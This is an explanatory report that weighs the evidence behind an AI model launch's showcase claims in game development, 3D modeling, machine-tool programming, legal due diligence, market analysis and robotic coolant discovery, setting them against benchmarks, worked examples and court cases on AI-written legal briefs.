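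Better checking did help. Dong and colleagues wrote a set of instructions and small programs that make an agent turn the design document into a list of things to test, play through them, and undo any repair that breaks something else. On 15 hard games, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 50.6 to 71.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 9.7 to 34.0. This suggests that Alibaba's approach of running the game and correcting it can work, as long as the checks cover the game's rules as well as how it looks.

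People who direct agents still do much better than agents alone. For each task, engineers spent 6 to 14 hours building a reference game with coding agents, and these games averaged 87.3 out of 90. The agents working alone had only an hour, but most stopped early, so more time by itself would probably not have closed the gap.

A game can meet its specification and still be dull, and CEGame-Bench doesn't measure enjoyment. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) does, by having people play pairs of games without knowing which agent made each one and choose the one they prefer. Agents work on each game for several hours and have to find or make dozens of 3D models themselves. The work is similar in scale to Alibaba's demonstrations, but the games are again browser games.

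### Connecting models to the engines

Engine companies are making this work easier for agents. *Epic Games Integrates Claude and Gemini into Unreal Engine 6* (Palumbo, 2026) describes the plans for Unreal Engine 6 that Epic Games presented in June 2026. An optional plugin will let an outside model use many of the engine's functions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Developers can choose Claude, Gemini or a custom model, so they should be able to use Qwen4-Max.

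In Epic's demonstration, the model furnished a room, then moved on to a city, placing roads and buildings and adjusting the lighting, materials and effects. It searched the project's library for objects that matched the request, such as a sofa or a lamp. Everything stayed editable, so the developer could still move the sofa by hand. An experimental version of the plugin already ships with Unreal Engine 5.8, according to *Steer the Best AI for Unreal Engine (Blueprint Path 2026)*, a blog post by Sorceress, a company that sells game-making tools.

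Epic and Alibaba describe much the same technology but divide the work differently between the person and the model. Alibaba emphasizes that the model finds and fixes its own mistakes. In Epic's version, a person watches the scene take shape in the editor and can step in at any point. Epic's arrangement looks safer for a studio today, since the directed agents did much better in CEGame-Bench.

*Google Playground and Unity Spark* (Takahashi, 2026) reported in October that Unity and Google were planning a joint platform for generating 3D games. In July, Unity's local company in China launched version 2.0 of its Tuanjie engine with an agent, Tuanjie Codely, that can already use Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Unity张俊波：世界模型来了，但“一句话生成游戏”还不现实* (刘, 2026).

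### From a prototype to a game people buy

A prototype lets a team test whether an idea is fun. A commercial game also has to run on many kinds of hardware, and often needs player accounts, servers for thousands of simultaneous players and years of updates. None of this shows in a launch video, and a browser prototype can do without nearly all of it.

张俊波, who runs Unity's Chinese company, told 刘 that he didn't believe in games generated from one sentence. His colleague 顾申华 argued that a generated world is mostly an asset, because a game also needs rules, balanced numbers and interactions that designers can control. 张俊波 expects AI to help teams of a few people, rather than one-person companies, enter the industry. He said such a team will still need someone who understands art and someone who understands programming, since AI-written code still has to be maintained.

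Both men sell an engine, so they have an interest in the answer. They made these remarks in July, before GPT-6 Astra and Qwen4-Max came out. The objection to one-sentence games applies even to a methodical agent, because a sentence leaves almost every design decision open. It applies less to an agent that works from a full design document, as in CEGame-Bench, or takes comments along the way, as promised with Live Delivery.

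Some developers think the engine companies are too cautious. 傅盛, the chairman of Cheetah Mobile, said he had waited three years for a game in the style of the mobile hit *Honor of Kings* and that Claude Fable 5.2 had made one in a night, as 华龙网 reported. Mark Kern, who led the team behind the original *World of Warcraft*, replaced Unreal Engine. PCGURU's *Bye-bye Unreal Engine?* (2026) reports that his team spent six months using AI to build its own engine for the game *Em-8ER* and that he says work now goes 93 times faster. No public benchmark supports that figure. Even Kern agrees that people need to understand game development to use AI in production.

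Cheaper development could also make it harder to earn a living from games. 张俊波 predicted that if development time falls from three months to three weeks, the first result will be a glut of similar games, and players' attention will become more expensive to win. Studios would then compete more on how well a game plays and how complete it is, the qualities that agents working alone most often failed to deliver in CEGame-Bench.

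Models are improving at design too. 爱范儿 describes *Battle Drones*, a strategy game that the programmer Simon Willison made with Claude Fable 5. The first version had resource gathering and combat, but Willison played it and found it boring. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make it much more fun, and later to move it to a different graphics library. The game now has seven maps, matches for two to four players, replays, medals and options that change the rules. The model came up with much of this from a very short request, but Willison had identified the problem himself.

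## Making 3D models and machined parts

To show that Qwen4-Max can make 3D models, Alibaba had it create objects and scenes in Blender and 3D-printed some of the results. Alibaba Cloud also reported a demonstration for manufacturers in which the model programmed a machine tool, reducing the time a person spent on each part from about 475 minutes to 24.

### Two ways to make a 3D object

A language model outputs text, so it makes a 3D object by writing commands for another program to carry out. Blender accepts commands in the programming language Python. For a table, the model might write a script that creates a box 120 cm long and 4 cm thick, puts a cylinder under each corner, applies a wood material to all five pieces and adds a lamp and a camera. Blender builds the geometry and renders a picture by calculating how light from the lamp would reach the camera. The harness can then show the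 model this picture so that it can correct the script.

The other way is to have a neural network generate the shape itself, usually as a mesh, a surface made of many small flat faces. Stevenson writes in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (2026) that early systems of this kind turned a picture into a printable mesh but inevitably got the dimensions wrong, which ruled out mechanical parts. A generated table may look perfect but have one leg 3 mm too short. The file contains no number for leg length to correct, whereas in a script the fix takes a few seconds.

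World models are networks that generate whole scenes a user can move around in. *继GPT后，Claude 、Qwen最新模型3D能力提升 大语言模型正向物理世界延伸？* (叶, 2026), a report in National Business Daily, cites analysts at China Post Securities who expect world models to develop alongside language models that use 3D software.

Generating a model works better than scripting it when the shape is hard to put into words or numbers. A network trained on enough images can reproduce tree bark or a crumpled coat without anyone describing each fold. Scripts suit things people already specify by measurements, such as furniture, buildings and machine parts. A project can also use both methods, for example by having a script import a generated tree into a Blender scene.

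### From Blender to the 3D printer

Alibaba's demonstration used scripts and software. According to 叶, Qwen4-Max took an idea from geometry through scene, materials and lighting to rendering in Blender. Later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a lamp modeled at twice the right size will look wrong on its table and throw its light too far, and adjusting the brightness won't solve the problem.

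Alibaba used these skills in its games and also sent some of the results to a 3D printer. A printed model must be a closed solid, whereas a rendered one needs only the surfaces that face the camera, so a statue with no back can look finished in a picture. Software called a slicer cuts the solid into thin layers and writes the movements of the print head for each one. The printer follows them whether or not the shape makes sense.

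A successful print rules out some faults that a picture can hide, such as a missing back or an arm that floats beside the body. It is weak evidence of accuracy unless the object had to fit something else. 叶 doesn't identify the printed objects or say whether anyone repaired the files first, which is common before printing. Alibaba suggested using the model to explore designs, create content and make prototypes, where an error of a millimetre often does no harm.

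### Alibaba's own test of work in Blender

On 14 October, a month before the launch, the Qwen team released a much harder test than making one printed object (IT之家, *223道题、2651条标准*, 2026). *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Alibaba staff, gave 13 models 223 jobs such as renovation proposals, product images and scientific illustrations. The agent had to deliver a Blender project that a designer could keep editing.

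An AI model then rendered each project from eight viewpoints, so a statue without a back would lose points. It marked the work against a list of requirements, about 12 per job, and opened the project file to check those that a picture can't settle. Half the score came from these requirements and half from visual quality. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Score out of 100 | Jobs meeting every requirement | Tool calls per job |
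|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.9 | 42.2% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.0 | 25.6% | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.7 | 11.7% | 168 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.6 | 10.3% | 73 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.5 | 1.8% | 58 |

Qwen4-Max wasn't out yet. Its predecessor came fifth of the 13 and met about two thirds of the requirements, weighted by importance, but it met all of them on only 23 of the 223 jobs. The number of jobs with every requirement met is probably the more useful figure for anyone hoping to hand over a project, because somebody has to find and fix whatever the agent missed.

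The failures show why several viewpoints are needed. In one job, GPT-6 Astra placed two people in a soybean field, but they disappeared when seen from the side. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol made a person who hovered above the grass instead of lying on it. The AI models generally did better on manufactured objects and buildings than on natural scenes and characters, which fits the strengths and weaknesses of scripts.

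Qwen4-Max checked its games by looking at them, but looking more often didn't guarantee a better result in *BlenderWorld*. Seed2.1 Pro viewed about 34 images per job and scored 51.3, while GPT-6 Astra viewed 15. An agent also has to recognize what is wrong and know which command will fix it, and Fang and colleagues note that their averages don't separate these skills.

The test gave each model only one attempt per job, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, may have favored other OpenAI models. Alibaba's staff had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, though, and they published a ranking that put their own flagship behind four competitors. To match GPT-6 Astra, Qwen4-Max would have to score 19 points more than Qwen3.8-Max. That is far more than its five-point gain on Work360, although points on the two tests aren't equivalent.

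### What rival models have made

The most widely shared 3D work by Claude Fable 5.2 is a short film. 叶 reports that a developer named Riley gave the model one prompt during a livestream. Fable 5.2 wrote Blender code that created a table, a laptop, lamps and characters, animated them and planned the camera's movements. It then rendered the film in 4K on ten rented GPUs, which took 52 minutes.

Those 52 minutes cover only the rendering, which Blender does without the language model, and they depend mostly on the hardware and on the film's length and complexity. If the work divided evenly, a single GPU of the same kind would have needed 8 hours and 40 minutes. Qwen4-Max could send an identical scene to the same ten GPUs and get the rendered film back just as fast. The model made the scene and the animation, and the report gives no time for that work.

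GPT-6 Astra drew attention to this kind of work in September, when China Post Securities argued that the model's use of Blender could make 3D content cheaper to produce. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out two days after Qwen4-Max, with improvements in mechanical modeling and physical simulation.

Engineers usually design parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software rather than Blender. A CAD file can describe a hole as a cylinder exactly 8 mm across, while a mesh would approximate it with flat faces. In May, *BenchCAD* (2026) tested models on writing and editing code for industry-standard parts, such as twist drills, and found that the models struggled with small details and had a poor understanding of CAD operations.

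Progress since then has been very fast. Stevenson (2026) reports in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on BenchCAD 2.1, while Fable 5.1 scored 0.444. Both ran in the same setup, using Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The test has 100 cases, including rebuilding parts from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 in BenchCAD's standard harness, and the benchmark's makers warn against comparing scores across harnesses. Stevenson gives no score for a Qwen model.

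With the company Diode Computers, Fable 5.2 also designed a speakerphone, a voice assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. It chose the components, laid out the circuit boards, wrote their software and modeled printable cases. A case is a much better test than an ornament because the board has to fit inside it. Alibaba's closest equivalent is its manufacturing demonstration.

### How to program a machine tool

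A milling machine makes a part by cutting metal away from a block, whereas a 3D printer builds an object up. A programmer plans the cutter's path with computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software, choosing the operations, such as drilling a hole or clearing a pocket, and putting them in order. Each operation needs a cutter, a rotation speed and a feed rate, the speed at which the cutter moves through the metal. The programmer also decides how many times to turn the block so that the cutter can reach every side.

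Reach is harder to judge than it sounds. Suppose a pocket is 45 mm deep and 20 mm wide, and the shop has a cutter 6 mm across that sticks out 30 mm from a holder 40 mm across. The cutter fits into the pocket easily, but the holder hits the rim before the tip reaches the bottom. *MillBill* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for milling, gives a simple test for this:

H − z ≤ L

Here z is the height of the spot to be cut and L is the usable length of the cutter. The holder in this example extends 17 mm beyond the cutter, so H is the height of the tallest part of the workpiece within 17 mm of the spot, an area which includes the rim. H − z is 45 mm but L is only 30 mm, so the programmer needs a longer cutter or another angle.

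Once the path is ready, the software simulates the cut. It removes every point of a virtual block that the cutter passes through, then compares what remains with the design. The comparison shows where the cutter would leave too much metal or gouge the part. Because the simulation is purely geometric, it won't show the cutter bending or vibrating, or the block slipping in its clamp.

*AI·具身会客厅｜对话奇塑科技CEO夏楠* (胡, 2026) is an interview with Xia Nan, the head of 奇塑科技, a startup that develops AI-based CAM. Xia said that users of desktop machines have to set more than a hundred parameters by hand, and that one mistake can ruin the part or the cutter. 胡 writes that training a specialist takes three to five years. Xia has an interest in describing the job as difficult, but once needed dozens of hours to make a first part on a desktop machine.

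### What the 24 minutes measure

In Alibaba's demonstration, Qwen4-Max generated the toolpaths and simulated them. Newzroom dot Africa reported that hands-on programming time per part fell by about 95%. This is one of the most useful figures from the launch because it compares human work before and after. If the figure holds up, a programmer saves about seven and a half hours per part.

The figure doesn't include the time the model spent working, or the time needed to cut and inspect the part. If Qwen4-Max ran overnight, the part may have taken longer from start to finish even though the programmer did far less work. That could still help a shop with several jobs waiting, since the programmer could work on the others in the meantime.

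The report also doesn't explain where the 475 minutes came from. An experienced programmer with saved templates works much faster than a beginner, so the saving depends heavily on who did the job before and whether anyone timed them. The number of parts matters too. An average of 24 minutes across fifty varied parts would be impressive, but a single part could have been an unusually good fit for the model.

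It's also unclear what the person did during the 24 minutes and who checked the program afterwards. Those minutes might include a careful review by a machinist, or only the time to upload a file and approve the result. Even if one program in ten were useless and someone had to redo it by hand, the average would rise to about 72 minutes, still 85% less than before. But this assumes that somebody notices the bad program before it runs and breaks a cutter.

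Newzroom dot Africa mentions simulated toolpaths but doesn't mention cutting any metal. For a shop owner, that is probably the biggest gap in the evidence, and one of the cheapest to close. Alibaba could machine ten of the parts, measure them and publish the results with the programs.

Even if the figure is right, the benefit depends on the size of the order, because programming happens once per design. The saving is 27 seconds per part in a run of a thousand identical brackets, but most of a day's work for a single replacement part. Small custom orders would benefit most, and 胡 reports that factories tend to put these off, sometimes for more than two months, because they take so much labor for so little money.

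### How much of the work the software does

In its figure, Alibaba credits Qwen4-Max with the whole improvement, but a good CAM program already handles much of the geometry. *MillBill* measures what the language model adds, which is rare. In its system, a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, revises a standard plan by choosing operations, cutters and speeds. Ordinary software computes the paths, simulates the cut and reports any errors back to the model. The system makes up to three attempts and keeps the best.

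In simulations of 100 parts from an online library, dedicated software paired with a language model left 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design. The same software reached 97.0% without a language model. The best agent that wrote its own geometry and toolpath code reached 94.3%. It ran on GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model than the one paired with the software, but left more than twice as much of the surface out of tolerance.

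The measure probably understates the language model's contribution, since it covers only the final shape and doesn't count a cutting speed that saves time or reduces tool wear. But it can also overstate the quality of a part, because a part with 97% of its surface in tolerance can still be scrap if the remaining 3% includes the hole for a bearing. Xia puts the precision of ordinary 3D printing at 0.1 to 0.2 mm and that of desktop milling at about ten times better, so 0.1 mm is a loose standard for a machined part.

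### One general model or several

Results like these bear on a debate in China over whether general language models will absorb 3D work or specialized models will survive. 叶 interviewed two people with somewhat different expectations. Bai Shuo, who supervises doctoral students at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said everyone agrees on the need for models of the physical world. The dispute is over whether to build them with the same technology as language models. Bai sees a strong trend toward a single system that uses one type of network for language, images and physics.

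Huang Xiaohuang, the chairman of the spatial-design software company 群核科技, expects people to reach most AI through a language model. But Huang thinks the language model can't do everything and will need specialized models alongside it, with the balance shifting as both improve. Huang's company sells spatial technology and would suffer if general models made that technology unnecessary. The two positions are similar, as 叶 says. In both, people could reach AI through a language model, and the main difference is how much else that model would need.

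The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 supports Bai's view, since a general model nearly doubled its CAD score in one release. The milling results support Huang's, because besides the path-planning software, *MillBill* uses a separate neural network, trained on machining features, to recognize holes, slots and pockets. Every Blender demonstration by Qwen4-Max or its rivals also relies on a program that people spent decades writing, which the language models have learned to operate but show no sign yet of replacing.

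A manufacturer may also prefer the smaller system, Qwen3.8-27B, because it has open weights and can run on the manufacturer's own computers. Using Qwen4-Max requires sending customers' designs to Alibaba or another host.

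## Reviewing a company's files before a stock-market listing

Alibaba's legal demonstration of Qwen4-Max was a review of a company's files, called due diligence, for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Newzroom dot Africa reported that the model organized 198 unstructured files and produced an 86-page report, with citations, on several legal issues. A legal review has no reference answer to check against, so anyone who wants to know whether it is right has to go back to the files. In August, Alibaba had already named legal document review as a use of Qwen3.8-Max.

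### What a missed clause can cost

A company that wants to list its shares publishes a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks, and lawyers check it against the company's documents. They look for doubts about who owns the shares, land and patents, as well as lawsuits, deals with the founders' relatives and missing permits. They also read the main contracts for terms that the listing could trigger.

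Suppose a founder owns 55% of a company with an $80 million loan that the bank can call in if the founder's stake falls below 50%. In the IPO, the company issues one new share for every four existing ones, which cuts the founder's stake to 44%. The company raises $100 million for a factory, but the bank can now demand $80 million of it. The clause that allows this may be one sentence in a scanned amendment saved under the wrong name. If the lawyers miss it, investors pay for a factory that the company may be unable to build.

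In the United States, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the filing for a share offering misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep the filing from being misleading. The company has almost no defense, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the filing. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the underwriters lost this defense because they had accepted management's answers without checking them against the company's records.

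Hong Kong puts much of the burden of this review on the sponsor, the bank that prepares a company for listing. The city's securities regulator fined UBS HK$375 million in 2019 for failures in this role. A bank that relied on a model's report would presumably have to persuade a court or regulator that this was a reasonable way to investigate.

### From 198 files to 86 pages

The files in such a review usually include contracts, minutes, licenses, spreadsheets and scans. An agent first has to turn the scans into text, and a missed digit can turn an $80 million loan into an $8 million one. It also has to notice things that plain text leaves out, such as a missing signature or a handwritten change in the margin. Qwen4-Max's ability to read images should help with both.

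Next, the agent sorts the documents. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) describes LEXI, an unfinished system from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS that does this for company mergers. LEXI assigns each document to a category and to the company it concerns, which matters when a group's subsidiaries have similar names. If an agent files the loan amendment under office leases, a later search of the loan documents won't find it.

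The agent then extracts the facts the lawyers need, such as amounts, dates and rights to cancel a contract. LEXI keeps the supporting passage and page number with each fact so a reader can trace it later.

Some of the facts will contradict each other. The share register may list the founder's stake as 55%, while a transfer agreement moves six percentage points to a brother. If the only copy of the agreement is unsigned, the founder may own 55% or 49%, and at 49% the bank could call in the loan even without an IPO. The agent should report the conflict and ask for the signed copy, as a good junior lawyer would, rather than choose the likelier figure.

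The number of files is also a problem. If they averaged ten pages of 600 tokens each, they would total about 1.2 million tokens, more than fits in Qwen4-Max's context window. The agent would have to work in batches and keep notes, and it might leave out a detail that seemed unimportant until a later document made it important.

In LEXI, lawyers correct the sorting and the extracted facts before the system uses them to prepare the report, and they remain responsible for legal assessments, recommendations, risk ratings and the final wording. Alibaba's pitch of finished work suggests that Qwen4-Max would work much longer without a person checking it, so an early mistake could pass through every later step. It's unclear whether a lawyer stepped in during the demonstration.

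### Errors that citations catch and errors they don't

A due-diligence report can contain a false statement or omit something it should include. Citations help reviewers catch false statements. If the report gives the loan as $8 million and cites page 12 of the agreement, a reviewer can open that page and see that the loan is actually $80 million. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading the other 197 files.

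A report can miss the most important problem in the files even if every citation is correct. If it omits the clause about the founder's stake, the reviewer has no citation to open that would lead to it. Correct citations may even make this worse, because a reviewer who has checked dozens of them without finding a mistake will probably trust the whole report more.

Checking a sample also says less about false statements than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 citations at random and finds none wrong. If the true share of wrong citations is p, the chance of such a clean sample is about (1 − p)⁶⁰. At the usual 95% confidence level, the upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

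(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/60 = 5%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after n checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At seven citations a page, an 86-page report would have about 600, of which as many as 30 could be wrong. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% would take about 300 checks without an error, which at three minutes each is 15 hours of work instead of three.

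The rule treats all citations as equally important, though some matter more than others. A sensible reviewer would check every citation behind a serious finding and sample the rest. The reviewer should also check whether a later amendment changed the cited clause, since a citation can point to a real page, quote it accurately and still support a false conclusion.

To find problems the report missed, a lawyer has to start from the files. If the lawyer read 20 of the 198 files, chosen at random, before seeing the report, and the report covered every problem in them, up to about 28 of the 198 could still contain something the model missed. Reading 20 whole files also takes far longer than opening 60 cited pages, and it may not reveal problems that appear only when two documents are compared, such as the share register and the transfer agreement. Alibaba could run a cheaper test by planting known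 problems in the files and counting how many the agent finds.

Alibaba did not report how many issues Qwen4-Max missed, how many of its citations were wrong or what lawyers thought of the report. It also did not report how long a person spent checking, although it gave a figure for human work in the machining demonstration. If the files came from a real company that had gone public, Alibaba could have compared the model's report with the one the company's lawyers wrote.

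### The same work with market data

Alibaba's finance demonstration involved similar work. *阿里的 Qwen4-Max 能当我们的炒股搭子吗？* (雷峰网, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max used 90 connected tools to collect data from several markets and analyze derivatives based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. It produced an Excel workbook and an editable slide deck, with a source for every number. Newzroom dot Africa reported that the model also cross-checked its sources.

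Numbers are easier to check than legal findings because a reviewer can recalculate them. 雷峰网 did this with a similar task, giving Qwen4-Max, Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same harness and frozen market data. It ran Qwen4-Max at both its default reasoning setting and Xhigh, which made five workbooks in total. All five had the core numbers right, but when the testers recalculated the files in Excel, only the one from Qwen4-Max's default setting had no error messages. In the other four, including the Xhigh one with its 9,247 formulas, some cells for volatility (how much prices swing) showed an error instead of a number.

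That is a good result for Qwen4-Max's default setting, but the errors in the other four were easy to see. A missing risk would be harder to notice, because the workbook would still recalculate correctly without it.

Qwen4-Max also did well on a larger finance test, made by the evaluation company Vals AI, with 449 private questions about the filings of US listed companies. An answer scores zero if one key figure is wrong. 雷峰网 reports that Qwen4-Max scored 66.68%, the highest of the same four models, though the lowest was only about five points behind.

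### How agents score on legal work

The closest test to Alibaba's legal demonstration is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that in each task, the agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work that a lawyer can review. The agent passes only if the work meets every item on a list of yes-or-no criteria. Omitting an issue on the list fails the whole task, so the benchmark penalizes omissions that a check of citations would never find.

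Vals AI (2026) runs the benchmark on tasks that Harvey keeps out of the public set. According to 雷峰网, Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max scored 21.3 on this version, HLAB-Vals-1.1, the highest of the models it compared. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.17% and GPT-6.1 Terra 1.67%, both near the bottom of Vals AI's list of 19 November. 雷峰网 reports that Alibaba's official results came from the Xhigh setting, so customers who use the default setting may get different results.

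With a score of 21.3, most of the failed work could still be nearly complete. If a task had 30 criteria and the agent had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 30, and so pass, only 21% of the time. But a law firm wouldn't know in advance which item was missing, and it could be something as important as a bank's right to call in a loan.

Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, launched its own version with 120 private tasks in areas including mergers, capital markets, tax and bankruptcy. In the current version, 1.1, it reports a "hallucination-gated" pass rate, which apparently means that work containing invented material fails even if it meets every criterion. This would penalize both false statements and omissions. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable with each other or with Qwen4-Max's 21.3.

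The earlier *PLawBench* (2026), published in January, also found that models struggled with both legal knowledge and reasoning. It marked their answers to 850 questions from 13 legal scenarios against about 12,500 criteria. The models it tested are now many months out of date.

Comparisons with human lawyers are rarer. In early 2025, Vals AI tested legal AI tools on seven tasks against lawyers from Cognia Law, a legal services company. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that Harvey's assistant entered six of them. The tools did well at finding and summarizing information in documents, while the lawyers did better at marking up contracts and researching US securities filings. AI has improved so much since then that the lawyers' lead may have disappeared. A bank today would learn more from comparing lawyers working alone with lawyers checking an agent's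 report, with the same files and the same number of hours.

### Who answers for the report

Courts have already penalized lawyers who didn't check what AI tools wrote. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a US insurance case, about nine of the 27 legal citations in a brief had errors, and at least two of the cited decisions didn't exist. The special master, appointed by the court to handle part of the case, found the brief persuasive at first but discovered the errors when looking up the decisions. In May 2025, the special master ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,100.

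A month later, the High Court in London ruled on a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers who use such tools have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and referred the solicitor to the regulator.

Both cases involved false statements, which an opponent in court has good reason to look for. But before an IPO, the company, its banks and its lawyers usually all want the listing to go ahead, so an omission may go unnoticed until the bank calls in its loan and the share price falls.

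The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much US lawyers should check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer who has AI summarize many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. A firm considering Qwen4-Max could run this test on the files from an old listing, if its duty of confidentiality to the client allows it to send them to wherever Alibaba would hold them. The opinion also says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spent, so much of the saving would go to the client.

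## Searching for a coolant molecule with a robotic laboratory

For its materials demonstration, Alibaba had Qwen4-Max look for a liquid to cool high-power chips in data centers. ITBear's *阿里推出Qwen4-Max，2.4T参数模型强化智能体编程* (2026) reports that the model worked on its own for 48 hours, screened 2.7 million candidate molecules, and produced a real sample of a new coolant after four rounds of design, synthesis and testing. Newzroom dot Africa reports that the run combined computation with a robotic "wet lab", where machines handle the chemicals, and that the lab validated the coolant. This result is easier to check than a legal review because any laboratory with a sample can measure the coolant.

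### What a coolant has to do

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and the coolant has to carry that heat away without getting too hot itself. The necessary flow depends on the liquid's heat capacity, the energy it takes to warm one kilogram by one degree:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Cooling a chip that gives off 1,000 watts takes about 1.4 liters of water a minute if the water is allowed to warm by 10°C. A typical insulating oil holds half as much heat per kilogram and is less dense, so the same chip needs about 3.6 liters of oil a minute. Oil is also thicker, which makes it harder to pump.

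Water conducts electricity once it picks up a little salt or metal, so data centers that use it keep it inside sealed pipes and metal plates mounted on the chips. In immersion cooling, the whole server sits in the liquid, so the liquid can't conduct electricity. ITBear doesn't specify which kind of cooling Alibaba's molecule is for.

Improving one property of a coolant often makes another worse. Larger molecules evaporate more slowly and are usually harder to ignite, but they flow less easily. Fluorine makes a liquid hard to burn and keeps it electrically insulating, but many fluorinated compounds persist in the environment for a very long time. The American company 3M, which sold widely used fluorinated coolants, announced in 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS, the family of chemicals they belong to, by the end of 2025.

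Preventing corrosion creates another conflict, because many additives that protect metal also add charged particles to the liquid, which make it conduct electricity better. 中国汽车报's *龙蟠第四代低电导率冷却液完成技术系统性升级* (2026) describes how the manufacturer 龙蟠 dealt with this in a coolant for electric cars. The company adjusted the formula more than a thousand times and ran more than 10,000 corrosion tests.

### From millions of candidates to a few samples

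A computer-led search begins with a list of numerical requirements. For a coolant, these might include a maximum viscosity and a minimum flash point, the temperature at which the vapor can catch fire. Whoever writes the list makes many of the important decisions. If they leave out toxicity, the search may well select a coolant that performs well but is poisonous.

The agent then needs candidate molecules, which it can take from a database or build from parts. For example, 300 groups of atoms for one end of a molecule, 300 for the other and 30 links to join them give 300 × 300 × 30 = 2.7 million combinations.

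Fast predictions rule out most of these molecules. A small neural network trained on measurements of liquids can estimate a property from a molecule's structure in about a thousandth of a second, so one processor could screen 2.7 million molecules in 45 minutes. *AIonopedia* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that screens in stages like this to find ionic liquids, which are salts that melt at low temperatures. The paper lists limited data and inaccurate predictions as obstacles. These are a particular problem in a search for new molecules, because predictions tend to be worst for molecules unlike any in the training data.

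Slower simulations then test the survivors. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026) explain in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* that researchers traditionally chose between fast methods that sacrifice precision and quantum-mechanical methods that are too slow for large jobs. Neural networks trained on the accurate results now offer a compromise between speed and precision. If a simulation takes ten minutes, running it on all 2.7 million candidates would keep one processor busy for 51 years, but 1,000 processors could handle 5,000 survivors in 50 minutes. The agent can also run this step. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) describes agents that carry out complex materials simulations from start to finish.

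Next, the laboratory makes a few of the best candidates. The agent must find a series of reactions that makes each molecule from chemicals the lab can get, then separate the product from leftovers and by-products. 复旦大学's *AI算机器干！这一“工厂”让科研OPC照进现实* (2026) identifies this purification as the step where most automated experiments get stuck. Purity is very important for an insulating coolant because a trace of salt could ruin the measurement of a good molecule.

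Finally, the agent compares the measurements with its predictions and uses the errors to improve later predictions. For example, if every sample with a certain link turns out 50% thicker than predicted, the agent can correct its estimates for the 90,000 candidates that contain this link, rank the list again and choose the next few to make.

### What fits into 48 hours

Screening 2.7 million molecules in 48 hours means screening about 16 a second. No chemistry laboratory works nearly that fast, so almost all of the screening must have been computational.

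For comparison, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one used a fast robotic laboratory to run 10,080 reactions in three months, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 powers AI chemist in robotic lab, boosting reaction yields*. That is about 112 a day. At that rate, Alibaba's laboratory would have run 224 reactions in 48 hours, or one for every 12,000 molecules on the list.

Qwen4-Max may not have evaluated all 2.7 million candidates, even on a computer. 凤凰网 reports that the model screened from among that many, while Newzroom dot Africa writes that it "explored" a space of that size. An agent can explore a space by sampling. If the first few hundred molecules with a certain link are all too thick, it can drop the other 90,000 or so without calculating anything for them. This is a sensible way to search, but it means the size of the space gives little idea of how much work the agent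 did.

The four rounds are more impressive than the 2.7 million candidates. If all four took place within the 48 hours, each had an average of 12 hours for choosing molecules, making them, purifying them and measuring the results. Many reactions are too slow for that. A diagram in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* shows that the reaction OpenAI and Molecule.one studied runs for 18 hours at 60°C. Four consecutive runs would take three days, not counting purification or measurement. Alibaba's laboratory either used faster chemistry, overlapped its rounds or did some of the work outside the 48 hours. ITBear's wording allows for the last possibility.

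It is also unclear how much people prepared beforehand. Somebody had to stock the chemicals, connect the instruments and decide which reactions the robots could perform. *AI 驱动的新材料智能研发与数据标准化* (张, 刘 and colleagues, 2025) sorts autonomous laboratories into levels from 0 to 5 according to their hardware, software and independence. Alibaba's laboratory could be near the top of that scale, or a technician could have carried the samples between machines. Either could loosely be called an autonomous run if the claim covers only the model's decisions and not the physical work.

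### What press coverage doesn't reveal

None of the three accounts names the molecule or gives any of its measured properties. They don't report how many samples the laboratory made, how many failed, who ran the laboratory or whether anyone repeated the result. None mentions a scientific paper or dataset.

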